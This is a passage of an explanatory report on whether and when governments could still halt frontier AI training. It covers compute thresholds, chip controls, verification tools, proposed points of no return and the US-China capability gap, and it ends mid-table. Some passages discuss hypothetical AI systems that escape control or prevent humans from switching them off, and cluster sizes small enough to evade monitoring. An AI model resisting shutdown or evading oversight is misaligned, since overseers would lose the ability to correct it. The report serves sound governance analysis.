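# When would it be too late to halt frontier AI? The proposed markers and the evidence for each

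## What would a halt on frontier AI have to stop?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given time, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude. A halt on frontier AI is an enforced stop to training models more capable than existing ones, lasting until some condition is met. People who want a halt mostly fear that far more capable systems would escape human control, or help someone build a biological weapon or start a war. Opponents answer that a country that stops would lose ground to its rivals, and that everyone would miss out on large benefits.

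Many people argue that governments could stop frontier AI development now but will lose the ability later, and they disagree about which event will mark the change. Whether any of them is right depends on what a halt would have to stop, which depends on how companies build and run frontier models.

### How companies build and run a frontier model

A frontier model consists of hundreds of billions to trillions of numbers called weights, which determine how it responds to what a user types. Training sets these weights. Software repeatedly runs huge amounts of text and other data through the model, measures how far the output is from the target, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Developers start with pre-training on broad datasets, then use post-training to adapt the model to particular kinds of work. They measure the size of the job by training compute, which is the total number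 of arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations (FLOP).

The arithmetic runs on specialized chips. Nvidia's H100, one of the most common in mid-2025, cost about $30,000 and performs roughly a quadrillion (10^15) operations a second. Developers install these chips in data centers, buildings with heavy power supply and cooling. The largest AI data centers house hundreds of thousands of chips, and training one of the most powerful models uses them for months, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

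Running a trained model to answer requests or do work is called inference. Running one copy takes far less hardware than training the model did, and anyone with the weights and enough chips can do it. Some companies therefore guard their weights closely, while others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

The remaining ingredient is people, whose work Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) divides into engineering and research. Engineering means writing code, setting up the machines and overseeing the training. Research matters to a halt because better algorithms get more capability from the same amount of compute.

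### Halts, pauses and pacing

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) defines a halt broadly, as a global moratorium on developing and deploying frontier systems until the field has good reason to think progress can resume without catastrophe. Barnett and Scher think that could take decades. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that thinks building superhuman AI with present methods would probably cause human extinction. Much of the technical writing on halting comes from MIRI, so many of the judgments that a halt is feasible come from people who want one.

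A halt in the narrower sense stops new training but lets people keep using existing models. A ban on existing models would go much further, since it would take away tools people already rely on. Unlike a pause, which lasts for a set time, a halt lasts until a condition is met. That condition is hard to write, and past treaties offer little help. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at arms-control and environmental treaties from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. Finke recommends a fixed period, after which a new organization would set the terms for resuming.

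Pacing is milder than any of these and means deliberately slowing the advance of capabilities without stopping it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for it in a September 2026 essay, which Ritchie (2026) cites in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*.

### The MIRI draft agreement

MIRI's Technical Governance Team wrote out in November 2025 what a halt could look like as a treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China, each with a veto, which other states would then join. (Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.) The central rule concerns training compute:

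- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is illegal.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer reports the run in advance and opens its code and data to inspection. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, developers need no permission.
- For models that predate the agreement, further training above 10^23 FLOP is illegal.

To enforce these limits, each state would have 120 days to find every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and bring it into a declared, monitored facility. The cutoff is based on how long a cluster would take to reach the thresholds. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, working at half their peak speed in a low-precision number format, would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Someone with a small private cluster could therefore train small models, but would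 need years to break the ban.

Finke points out that a cap on compute does not stop progress by itself, because data and algorithms keep improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. Their draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips. It also restricts research into spreading one training run across distant sites, because that would make cheating easier. Companies could still run their existing models, and developers of self-driving cars or medical tools could apply for exemptions. If a state broke the rules, the coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft adds that states could carry out narrow cyber or military strikes on the facilities involved if all else failed.

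The proposed limit is far below the compute used for today's largest training runs. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5×10^26 FLOP, or 500 times the limit. On the same assumptions about chip speed, a data center with 100,000 H100s would reach the 10^24 FLOP limit in under three hours and complete a run the size of Grok 4's in about two months, while sixteen H100s would need a thousand years for the larger run. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit below the frontier to leave a margin for better algorithms. They compare it to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required navies to scrap ships they already had.

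It is less certain how far the newest models exceed the ban's limit. Developers disclose so little that Epoch AI has had to infer the training compute of several models from their performance, and Ritchie argues that companies should publish the number. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post of December 5, Anthropic recently stated that its frontier models mostly used no more than 10^26 FLOP, and in many cases considerably less. A reply to the post narrows this to most of the Claude models released in 2026 and notes that the strongest ones may be exceptions. A run of 10^26 FLOP would still be 100 times over the limit. The poster worries that if leading models need less compute than outsiders assumed, smaller clusters that nobody monitors may soon be enough to make dangerous ones.

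### Who controls what a halt would act on

A halt could work through chips, money, companies, states, research knowledge or published weights, and no single party controls them all. A few manufacturers control the supply of new chips, and data center owners control those already installed. Investors, lenders and customers supply the money and could in principle withhold it.

Companies decide when to start a training run, within the laws of the countries where they operate, and only a few of them matter at the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI accounted for around 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and the AI labs inside Google and Meta for roughly another 15%. Much of the rest served cloud customers and systems such as video recommendation. An order addressed only to the leading labs would leave out at least half of the world's AI computing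 power, some of which is available for rent.

States have authority over the companies and buildings on their territory. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of global AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. The US government could therefore shut down most of the world's AI computing power without any other country's agreement, though a lasting halt would also need China's participation.

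Research knowledge is harder to control. Some of it is in published papers, which nobody can withdraw, and some is in the heads of skilled people. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* estimates that hundreds or low thousands of people can improve frontier algorithms, though it says a conservative count could be much higher. Scher and colleagues put the number in the thousands or tens of thousands. Governments could forbid certain experiments and interview researchers to check for violations. Nobody can control published weights once enough people have copied them. Scher and colleagues accept that a treaty could not stop people from using such models, but they think it could stop large modifications, because those require chips.

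### Why chips are the main handle

Nearly every proposal for a halt focuses on chips, because so few firms can make them. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates around 90 percent of the most advanced processors that go into them, and Scher and colleagues believe that only two or three plants support the manufacturing process most AI chips use. TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. Two or three firms dominate the special memory that AI chips require. Replicating this supply chain would probably take even an advanced country more than a decade, according to the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. China has started, but so far on a smaller scale. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing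 capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

The chips are also hard to hide once installed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, which requires transmission lines or a power plant. A site inside a mountain would still be hard to hide. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* estimates that the generators in the Cheyenne Mountain military bunker in Colorado could probably run around 10,000 of the most advanced chips, but would burn about a tank truck of diesel every day.

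The same text concludes from these facts that it looks quite possible for states to detect and monitor every relevant data center, as long as a cutting-edge model takes more than 100,000 chips to train. But a developer can use fewer chips for longer. On the assumptions used above, 10,000 H100s would take about four months to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, the ceiling Anthropic reportedly gave for most of its 2026 models. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably still find a site of 10,000 chips. They are unsure about 1,000, and think clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

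Scher and Thiergart had less confidence in searching for buildings. They expected that a state could too easily hide AI chips among other computers or split a training run between several sites, and they preferred to track each chip from the factory onward. Tracking can also miss chips that are smuggled. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia, enough to buy 100,000 H100s at the mid-2025 price.

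### The off switch and how long it would take to build

Barnett and Scher distinguish the decision to halt frontier AI development from the ability to halt it. Their "Off Switch" is the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that governments would need to halt it on demand. They argue that people who disagree about whether development should halt can still agree to build the Off Switch, since its monitoring would also help against terrorism and other security threats.

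*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists 35 measures and rates 15 of them as facing no technological hurdles, including inspecting data centers and tracking chip shipments. It rates 12 as needing significant work, and the other eight, including chips that reliably report their own location, lack even working prototypes. The paper also distinguishes the power to restrict training from the power to restrict inference, because a cap on training does little about a dangerous model that has already been trained.

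Scher and Thiergart estimated how long states would need to design and deploy the main tools:

| Tool | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Registries of chips and data centers, satellite imagery, inspections of chip factories | Under 1 year |
| Chips manufactured so that they are useful only for inference | 1–4 years |
| Chips that show signs of tampering | 1–5 years |
| A data center that both sides trust, where inspectors re-run samples of declared work without leaking secrets | 1–6 years |
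| A secure processor in a tamper-proof case, added to each AI chip to check or limit what the chip does | 2–5 years |

Scher and Thiergart call the assumptions behind these figures "very optimistic" and have low confidence in most of the numbers. They assume worldwide political will like that of the United States after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and treat the labor of thousands of people as easy to obtain. The remaining development time also doesn't shrink unless someone does the work. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on secure on-chip mechanisms and still expected them to take two to five more years.

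*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND that does not argue for a halt, divides the tools in much the same way. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programs, staff interviews and ordinary espionage could provide some assurance with little preparation. They expect states to be able to get around checks built into or attached to the chips until engineers make substantial progress on these checks.

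Most of the slow items on the list are for supervising chips that keep running. If a chip has no power, inspectors need only confirm that it is off, and the MIRI draft requires chips to be powered off wherever nobody can verify what they are doing. A crude halt could therefore begin well before the better tools are ready, but it would shut down services that people use. A less disruptive option is to limit the speed of connections between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together must exchange far more data than chips that only run one, so this limit would block large training runs and still allow inference. Scher and Thiergart think this needs only minor changes to existing technology, though it does require inspectors on site.

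Barnett and colleagues also describe a moratorium on making new AI chips, which rival states could verify easily because the factories are few and large. It would leave every existing chip in place, so its value depends on when it starts. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, each year of delay would more than triple the capacity that a moratorium leaves in place.

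## What does it mean to say that a halt has become infeasible?

People who say it is too late to halt frontier AI can mean that nobody has the technical means, that nobody has the power, that those with the power would not accept the sacrifices involved, or that a halt would not last. They rarely specify which they mean, though the claims need different evidence. An engineer could refute the claim about technical means by building the missing tool. The claim about sacrifices is much harder to test beforehand because it depends on what voters and officials would tolerate in an emergency.

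### Four claims behind one word

Nobody yet knows how to prove that a company has deleted a model. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and normal training leaves copies on many machines. A company could destroy every copy of a dangerous model and still be unable to convince a rival government that it had. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) calls this an unsolved problem and concludes that it would cost far less never to train such a model. Verified deletion is infeasible in the most literal sense, since no amount of money or political will would make it possible until someone invents a method.

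In other cases the tools exist but no single actor has enough power. The US government could close American data centers, but it has no authority over Chinese ones. The Daily Wire opinion piece *Bernie Sanders’s AI Pause Grants Big Tech Its Wildest Dreams* argues that Chinese models trail by only months, so a pause would leave Americans with less American AI and more dependence on foreign technology. This is an argument against acting alone, and states could instead combine their power, though they have not yet set up a way to do so. MIRI head Malo Bourgon told Canadian parliamentarians, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that the world cannot yet agree on a stop, verify it and enforce it, and he urged governments to build that ability. On this view, a halt is not yet feasible but could become so.

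A government might also have both the tools and the power to halt AI and still refuse. Harpaz (2026), in *We need a hardware moratorium now*, expects the growing economic cost of stopping to make a halt politically impossible, "likely within a few years". Harpaz thinks a halt today would cause a severe market correction and probably a recession, but that the country would survive it. One reader replied that public concern about wages is rising, which would push politicians toward a halt. The economic damage people will accept depends partly on how frightened they are, so an estimate of the cost is not enough to determine whether a halt is politically possible.

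Finally, governments might impose a halt that then collapses. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. At the start, the follower gets 81% of its progress by picking up the leader's ideas. As the follower closes the gap, it has fewer of those ideas to pick up, so it would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. The leader would have those months to notice cheating and respond. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and in Gan's example compute doubles every six months. After two years of pause, a cheating follower would therefore need only 5.74 months to catch up.

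The less time there is to respond, the more monitoring it takes to deter cheating. Once catch-up time falls below 6.89 months, adequate monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to the countries. In Gan's example, this happens 18.9 months into the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring delays it to month 31.8, while doubling the cost rules out cooperation from the start. Gan presents these numbers as a scenario, not an estimate of real capabilities, and they depend on a monitoring cost that nobody has measured, so the mechanism is more convincing than the date. The time to respond shrinks because compute keeps growing, so one possible remedy is for the pause to stop chip production too, which would slow or stop that growth.

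A failed halt could be worse than no halt. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher now at the nonprofit AI Futures Project, argues in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that if a deal broke down, developers would resume the race with ten or even a hundred times more compute. His group therefore proposes that each side be able to destroy the other's new data centers if the deal breaks down.

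### Alfour's two points of no return

Gabriel Alfour co-founded the AI safety start-up Conjecture and, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking, advises the policy nonprofit ControlAI. He describes two points of no return. The hard one comes when AI systems are powerful and intelligent enough to prevent humanity from turning them off. The soft one comes when people no longer want to turn them off, perhaps because the systems are too intertwined with the economy, the military, geopolitics or people's romantic lives. Alfour thinks the soft point gets too little attention, is roughly as irreversible as the hard one, and will quite likely come first.

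One reader answered that the soft point had clearly passed already. Another recalled that OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5, then brought it back for paying customers because people liked it. Users can evidently get a company to reverse a product decision, but that is weak evidence about a halt on training, because such a halt would have left GPT-4o running.

Both of Alfour's points concern switching off existing systems, which a halt in the narrow sense does not require. Dependence on today's models also makes a narrow halt harder, but less directly. Barnett notes that investors in data centers are counting on further progress, so some would lose money even if every current model stayed available.

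Alfour also described the soft point as the moment when too little geopolitical will remains to turn the systems off. A critic objected that will rises and falls, so its absence at any moment cannot be a point of no return. Xi Jinping, the critic suggested, might decide that superintelligence had to be stopped and commit China to that demand. A collapse in the labor market might also bring opponents of AI to power, though elections every four years might be too slow. Alfour replied that the point comes only when there is no going back, as could happen if institutions became so captive that no independent will to govern remained. A government that currently has no interest in regulating would not meet that definition.

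This answers the objection, but it leaves a marker that is very hard to observe. A government that does not want to regulate AI looks much like one that no longer can, at least until a crisis gives it a reason to try.

The will to halt also depends on what each country expects of the others. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes independently of it, gives a hypothetical example in which the risk of human extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if a rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If you expect the rival to rush, you have a reason to rush too. If you expect the rival to hold back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, and winning may not be worth that. Both rushing and restraint can sustain themselves, so people who insist that nobody will ever agree to a halt may help make that true. The example no longer holds if one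 government does not believe in the danger, because that government may rush whatever the other does.

### Why the decisive date could come early

Kokotajlo made a related argument about timing in *The Date of AI Takeover Is Not the Day the AI Takes Over*. People often plan as if they have until AI systems visibly hold political power. Kokotajlo argues that the date that matters is when people working to reduce the risk lose most of their ability to do so, which could be years earlier. The post gives three ways this could happen:

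- A developer has a superhuman AI that it still keeps contained, but nobody knows how to make it safe and other developers will soon have their own. There is too little time to convince them of the danger.
- Weaker AI systems earn so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow their development.
- AI-driven persuasion makes politics so tribal that governments and AI projects can no longer take the risk seriously.

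The general point is hard to dispute, since people have to prevent something before it happens, but it does little to establish the date. One critic argued that a point of no return exists only relative to a particular kind of intervention, and gave the example of a one-kilogram ball falling toward the ground. How long a net can still catch the ball depends on the net's strength. Gravity adds 9.8 units of momentum each second, so a net that can absorb 19.6 units works for the first two seconds, and one twice as strong works for four.

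Kokotajlo agreed, and noted that the post had defined the date relative to a group of people and their current influence. Saying it is "too late" to halt AI is likewise incomplete without saying who would act and how. It could be too late for a few researchers to change a company's plans even though the United States and China could still close its data centers.

### What older theories of technology predict

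The worry that societies notice a technology's dangers too late is much older than frontier AI. In 1980 David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, people can control a technology but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes this later difficulty to groups that form around a technology and have an interest in keeping it.

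Collingridge thought that long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and specialized infrastructure make a technology harder to correct. Frontier data centers have all four. But he did not conclude that later control was hopeless, and his recommendations included choosing options with a low "control cost", the cost of applying a remedy once a decision turns out to be mistaken. The Off Switch that Barnett and Scher propose would lower this cost for AI.

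Collingridge's dilemma fits AI imperfectly. Genus and Stirling report the criticism that its division into early and late is too simple, and AI supports that criticism. Many researchers warned of severe harms before any occurred, so governments face a disputed danger more than an unknown one. Control could also get easier in some ways, because although chips are spreading, the tools to supervise them could improve if someone funds the work. Most importantly, "costly and slow" does not mean impossible, and the dilemma gives no date after which control would become impossible.

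The historian Thomas Hughes, who studied the growth of electric power, called a similar tendency technological momentum. The Society Pages explains that successful systems grow more resistant to change as people invest money in factories, become emotionally invested in their careers, and accumulate equipment. *Momentum* adds that a large system tends to continue in the same direction indefinitely once people have made and carried out the basic decisions. If AI follows this pattern, labs, chip makers and power companies will keep pushing for larger models even if the original reasons weaken.

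A stronger force can still overcome a tendency, though. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) stresses that in Hughes's account technology does not drive itself, and social pulls and constraints help decide its course. A government ban would be one such constraint. Hughes's momentum also has no units, so we cannot use it to work out when an industry has become too big to stop, as an engineer can use physical momentum to work out how much force will stop an object.

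In 1989 the economist Brian Arthur described a more exact mechanism, called increasing returns. Suppose people choose one at a time between technologies A and B, and each earlier user of a technology adds *r* to its value for the next user. Someone who prefers A by *d* will still choose B once B leads by more than *d/r* users. From then on everybody chooses B, even if A would have served them better in the long run. Small accidents early on can decide which technology wins. Genus and Stirling note that this "lock-in" is related to Collingridge's idea that technologies become entrenched.

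In Arthur's model, users find it harder and harder to leave a popular technology by their own choice. To get a person who prefers A to choose it, a government would have to tax B by more than *r* times B's lead, minus *d*. The necessary tax rises with every new user of B, but a large enough tax would always work. The model's users choose freely between two products, so it leaves out what matters most for a halt, which is that a halt would bind everyone at once.

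### Four tests for a marker

These theories describe a rising price, and none of them contains a point at which stopping becomes impossible. Anyone who proposes such a point for AI therefore has more to show. A marker should pass four tests:

- **Mechanism:** A chain of causes leads from the event to the failure of a specified kind of halt by specified actors.
- **Measurable threshold:** Observers can tell whether the event has happened, preferably before it does.
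- **Irreversibility:** Nobody can undo the change in time for a halt to work.
- **Block or price:** The event removes every workable way to halt, as opposed to making a halt more expensive or intrusive.

Barnett's paper is the most systematic attempt to sort the candidates. It lists 15 pathways by which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates five as almost impossible to reverse, six as difficult and four as reversible. The five rated almost impossible to reverse are all technical: better algorithms, new methods that need much less training compute, the development of a catastrophically dangerous model, the release of one, and the release of AI that can operate and copy itself without people. Barnett rates the influence of AI companies and states' refusal to accept inspections as reversible, and dependence on AI as difficult to reverse. These are one researcher's judgments,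 but they fit the objection to Alfour, because political will can return after it is lost, but knowledge of an algorithm can't be erased.

The weak point of these markers is their thresholds. Barnett writes that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many or, before a model is trained, what it will be able to do. Barnett therefore advises governments to act early, which is reasonable if preparation takes few resources. But the same uncertainty makes it hard to argue that any particular year is the last chance to halt.

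We can illustrate the tests with the claim that better algorithms will allow dangerous training that inspectors can't detect. This claim has a clear mechanism. The largest cluster that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored, 16 H100 chips, would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Suppose that training a frontier model takes 10^26 FLOP today, the reported ceiling for most of Anthropic's models. If better algorithms cut that a hundredfold, the unmonitored cluster could train an equally capable model in those two years.

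The threshold is only partly measurable. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A hundredfold reduction would take a little over four years at the slower rate and about 13 months at the faster one. Both figures assume that research continues at its present pace, which a halt would be meant to prevent. They also concern a model as capable as today's, and nobody knows whether models become dangerous enough to matter at that level.

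The claim does well on irreversibility, since governments could not withdraw methods that thousands of people already know.

Whether this trend blocks a halt depends on how far it goes. Once 16 chips are enough, governments can lower the limit and inspect smaller clusters, or cap the memory of unmonitored ones. A halt would then be more intrusive but still possible. At a threefold annual improvement, going from 16 chips to a single H100 would take another two and a half years. Barnett thinks control through compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. The claim therefore identifies a plausible point of no return, but one that comes after the first rule stops working.

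### Who has proposed which marker

Some people tie their claims to AI that improves AI. Kokotajlo's median forecast is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, wrote in November 2026 that it is hard to imagine humanity keeping control of AI that improves itself without constraints, and that decisions over the next year will have great consequences (Faisal 2026, *Meta's AI Chief Says Superintelligence Is Arriving*).

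Others say that governments can still act. Andrea Miotti (2026) makes this point in the title of *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, and Carlsmith calls substantial restraint "a live possibility". AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes the United States and China acting to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group considers this "plausible enough to aim for", and its authors put the chance of something like it at 5% to 20%.

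Some people also doubt that anyone could ever have prevented superintelligence. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that researchers at the AI Futures Project think people can slow superintelligence but cannot stave it off. That sounds stronger than the group's plan suggests, since the plan would let a pause continue indefinitely if researchers could not make AI safe. A reader of Kokotajlo's post suggested that if safe AI is impossible, the point of no return was 1837, the year Charles Babbage described a general-purpose computer.

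| Who | Proposed marker or position | Date or threshold implied |
|---|---|---|
| The Daily Wire | Chinese models are too close for an American pause to work | Already passed; a gap of months |
| Harpaz | The economy depends too heavily on AI spending | Within a few years of 2026 |
| Wang, in Faisal | AI improves itself without constraint | No date; decisions in the year from November 2026 matter greatly |
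| Kokotajlo, in 80,000 Hours | AI fully automates AI research | End of 2028 (median forecast) |
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Frontier training no longer needs huge, visible data centers | Fewer than 100,000 chips |
| Scher and colleagues | Consumer computers become dangerous | No date; compute needed falls threefold a year |
| Barnett | Any of 15 pathways, including the release of a catastrophically dangerous model | No date; perhaps visible only afterward |
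| Alfour, hard point | AI can prevent people from turning it off | No date |
| Alfour, soft point | People no longer want to turn AI off, or no independent will to govern remains | No date; probably before the hard point |
| Gan | A secret breakout would succeed too fast for rivals to respond | Month 18.9 of a pause, in one example |
| Bourgon, in openparliament.ca | States have not yet built the ability to halt | Not open yet |
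| Miotti; Carlsmith | Governments can still act | Still open; no closing date |
| AI Futures Project | Governments can still delay superintelligence | Delay from 2030 to 2040 |
| AI Futures Project, as Axios reports | People can slow superintelligence but not prevent it | Prevention not possible |
| Reader of Kokotajlo's post | The invention of the computer settled the matter, if safe AI is impossible | 1837 |

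## How far behind the American frontier are Chinese models?

The argument that Chinese models are too close for an American pause to work depends on the size of the gap, and published estimates varied widely in 2026. Stanford University's AI Index called the gap "effectively closed", as China Daily reported in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). In May, a US government testing center put it at about eight months. In July, Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead*. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind.

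Estimates of the gap differ mostly because people measured different things. Broad sets of tests, with scores converted into months of lag, put the leading Chinese models of April to July 2026 between four and ten months behind at release. Kimi K3, the strongest, was about five months behind. Chinese models came much closer to American ones in chat and everyday coding than on unfamiliar problems.

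### What a gap of 3% means

Stanford put the gap between American and Chinese models at 2.7% in March 2026, using scores from Arena, a website where visitors ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. According to Caixin's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led with 1,503 points, and the Chinese model Dola-Seed-2.0 trailed by about 40. On this kind of scale, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a vote. A 40-point lead means that voters would choose the American model about 56 times out of 100.

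The percentage is uninformative, unlike the vote share, because the starting point of the scale is arbitrary. If Arena subtracted 1,000 points from every rating, the same votes would produce a gap of about 8%. Caixin also reports that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, trailed the best American model by 0.4% in February 2025, so by this measure the gap grew over the following year.

Bloomberg Intelligence, a research arm of the financial news company, put the gap at 15% early in 2026, 9% in May, 6% in June (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026) and 3% in October. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026), explains that the October figure compares two scores on LiveBench, a test of questions, puzzles and tasks. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. None of Bloomberg's figures is based on Arena votes.

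LiveBench scores have a true zero, so percentage differences between them are meaningful, but they also have a maximum, and differences shrink as models approach it. DeepSeek's model missed about 14% more points (18.9 against 16.6). Only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. Robert Lea, the Bloomberg analyst behind the figure, considered DeepSeek's model comparable to the leading American systems but warned that such rankings keep changing.

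Other organizations combine several tests into an index. The testing firm Artificial Analysis describes its Intelligence Index on its page *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The index combines ten tests, which cover office work, coding, science problems and factual recall, among other things. The blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated in July that agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of the index's weight, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser.) Chinese developers do well on these tasks, so the index shows a small gap. Scaling01 considers the index a good guide to everyday usefulness but a poor one to general ability.

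### How test scores become months

Item response theory avoids some of these problems. Psychologists developed it to grade students who had answered different exam questions, and it estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. Here the models are the students. In the simplest version, a model of ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*)).

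If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. A task that every model solves gets a low difficulty, so it has little influence on the comparison between two strong models.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same idea to whole benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). As scaling01 explains, each benchmark has a difficulty (the ability needed to score 50%) and a slope (how fast scores rise with ability). The models don't all have to take the same tests, and nobody has to decide by hand how much each benchmark counts. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point represents a little under a month of progress.

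Analysts convert a Chinese model's score into a lag, called the backward-looking gap, by finding when American models first reached the same score. This method reduces many skills to a single number, so a model that is excellent at coding and weak at mathematics can score the same as one that is fairly good at both.

### The government test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

The eight-month estimate comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing center. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, in April and published the results on May 1. It used nine benchmarks in five domains: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two of the benchmarks were held out, with tasks that were not public, which matters because a model may have seen the answers to a public test in its training data.

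| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (software, held out) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract reasoning, held out) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| FrontierScience (science) | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
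| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| Estimated ability | 800 | 999 | 1,260 |

On CAISI's scale, a 200-point lead triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek V4 Pro by 460 points, so its odds are 3^(460/200), or about 12.5, times as high. If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, or at odds of 1 to 1, GPT-5.5's odds are about 12.5 to 1, so it succeeds about 93% of the time.

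The same calculation shows why the models score almost equally on easy tests. If DeepSeek's model solves a task 97% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 99.8% of the time. The same difference in ability therefore produces a gap of 43 percentage points on a task of medium difficulty and less than three on an easy one. The three mathematics tests in the table are almost useless for telling these models apart.

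DeepSeek's own results made V4 Pro look about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Both findings can be accurate because they rest on different tests. In CAISI's table, V4 Pro matches Opus 4.6 on most of the mathematics and science tests but falls well behind on hacking and on both held-out tests, none of which appeared in DeepSeek's report.

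Outsiders cannot inspect the tasks in private benchmarks or repeat the tests. CAISI built PortBench itself and had not yet published a detailed description of it. CAISI is also an agency of one of the two competing governments. It weights each domain equally, and ARC-AGI-2 is the only one of the nine benchmarks in its domain, so the two held-out tests carry about 30% of the total weight. Adding the hacking test brings the share to half.

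Several facts suggest that CAISI did not choose tests to make DeepSeek look bad. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond to check its setup. The ARC Prize Foundation, not CAISI, made ARC-AGI-2. The hacking benchmark, where DeepSeek's model did worst, is public. Most importantly, Epoch AI got a similar result from a different mix of tests, scoring DeepSeek V4 Pro at 149.2, just below GPT-5.

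### Which model stands for China?

DeepSeek's lag was eight months, but those of other Chinese developers may have differed. Epoch AI's scores as of September 1, 2026, can be used to estimate the lag for several models. Each Chinese model below is compared with two American models, the last record-setter that scored lower and the first that scored higher. The lag is measured from each American model's release date to the Chinese model's.

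| Chinese model, 2026 release | ECI | American models just below and above | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
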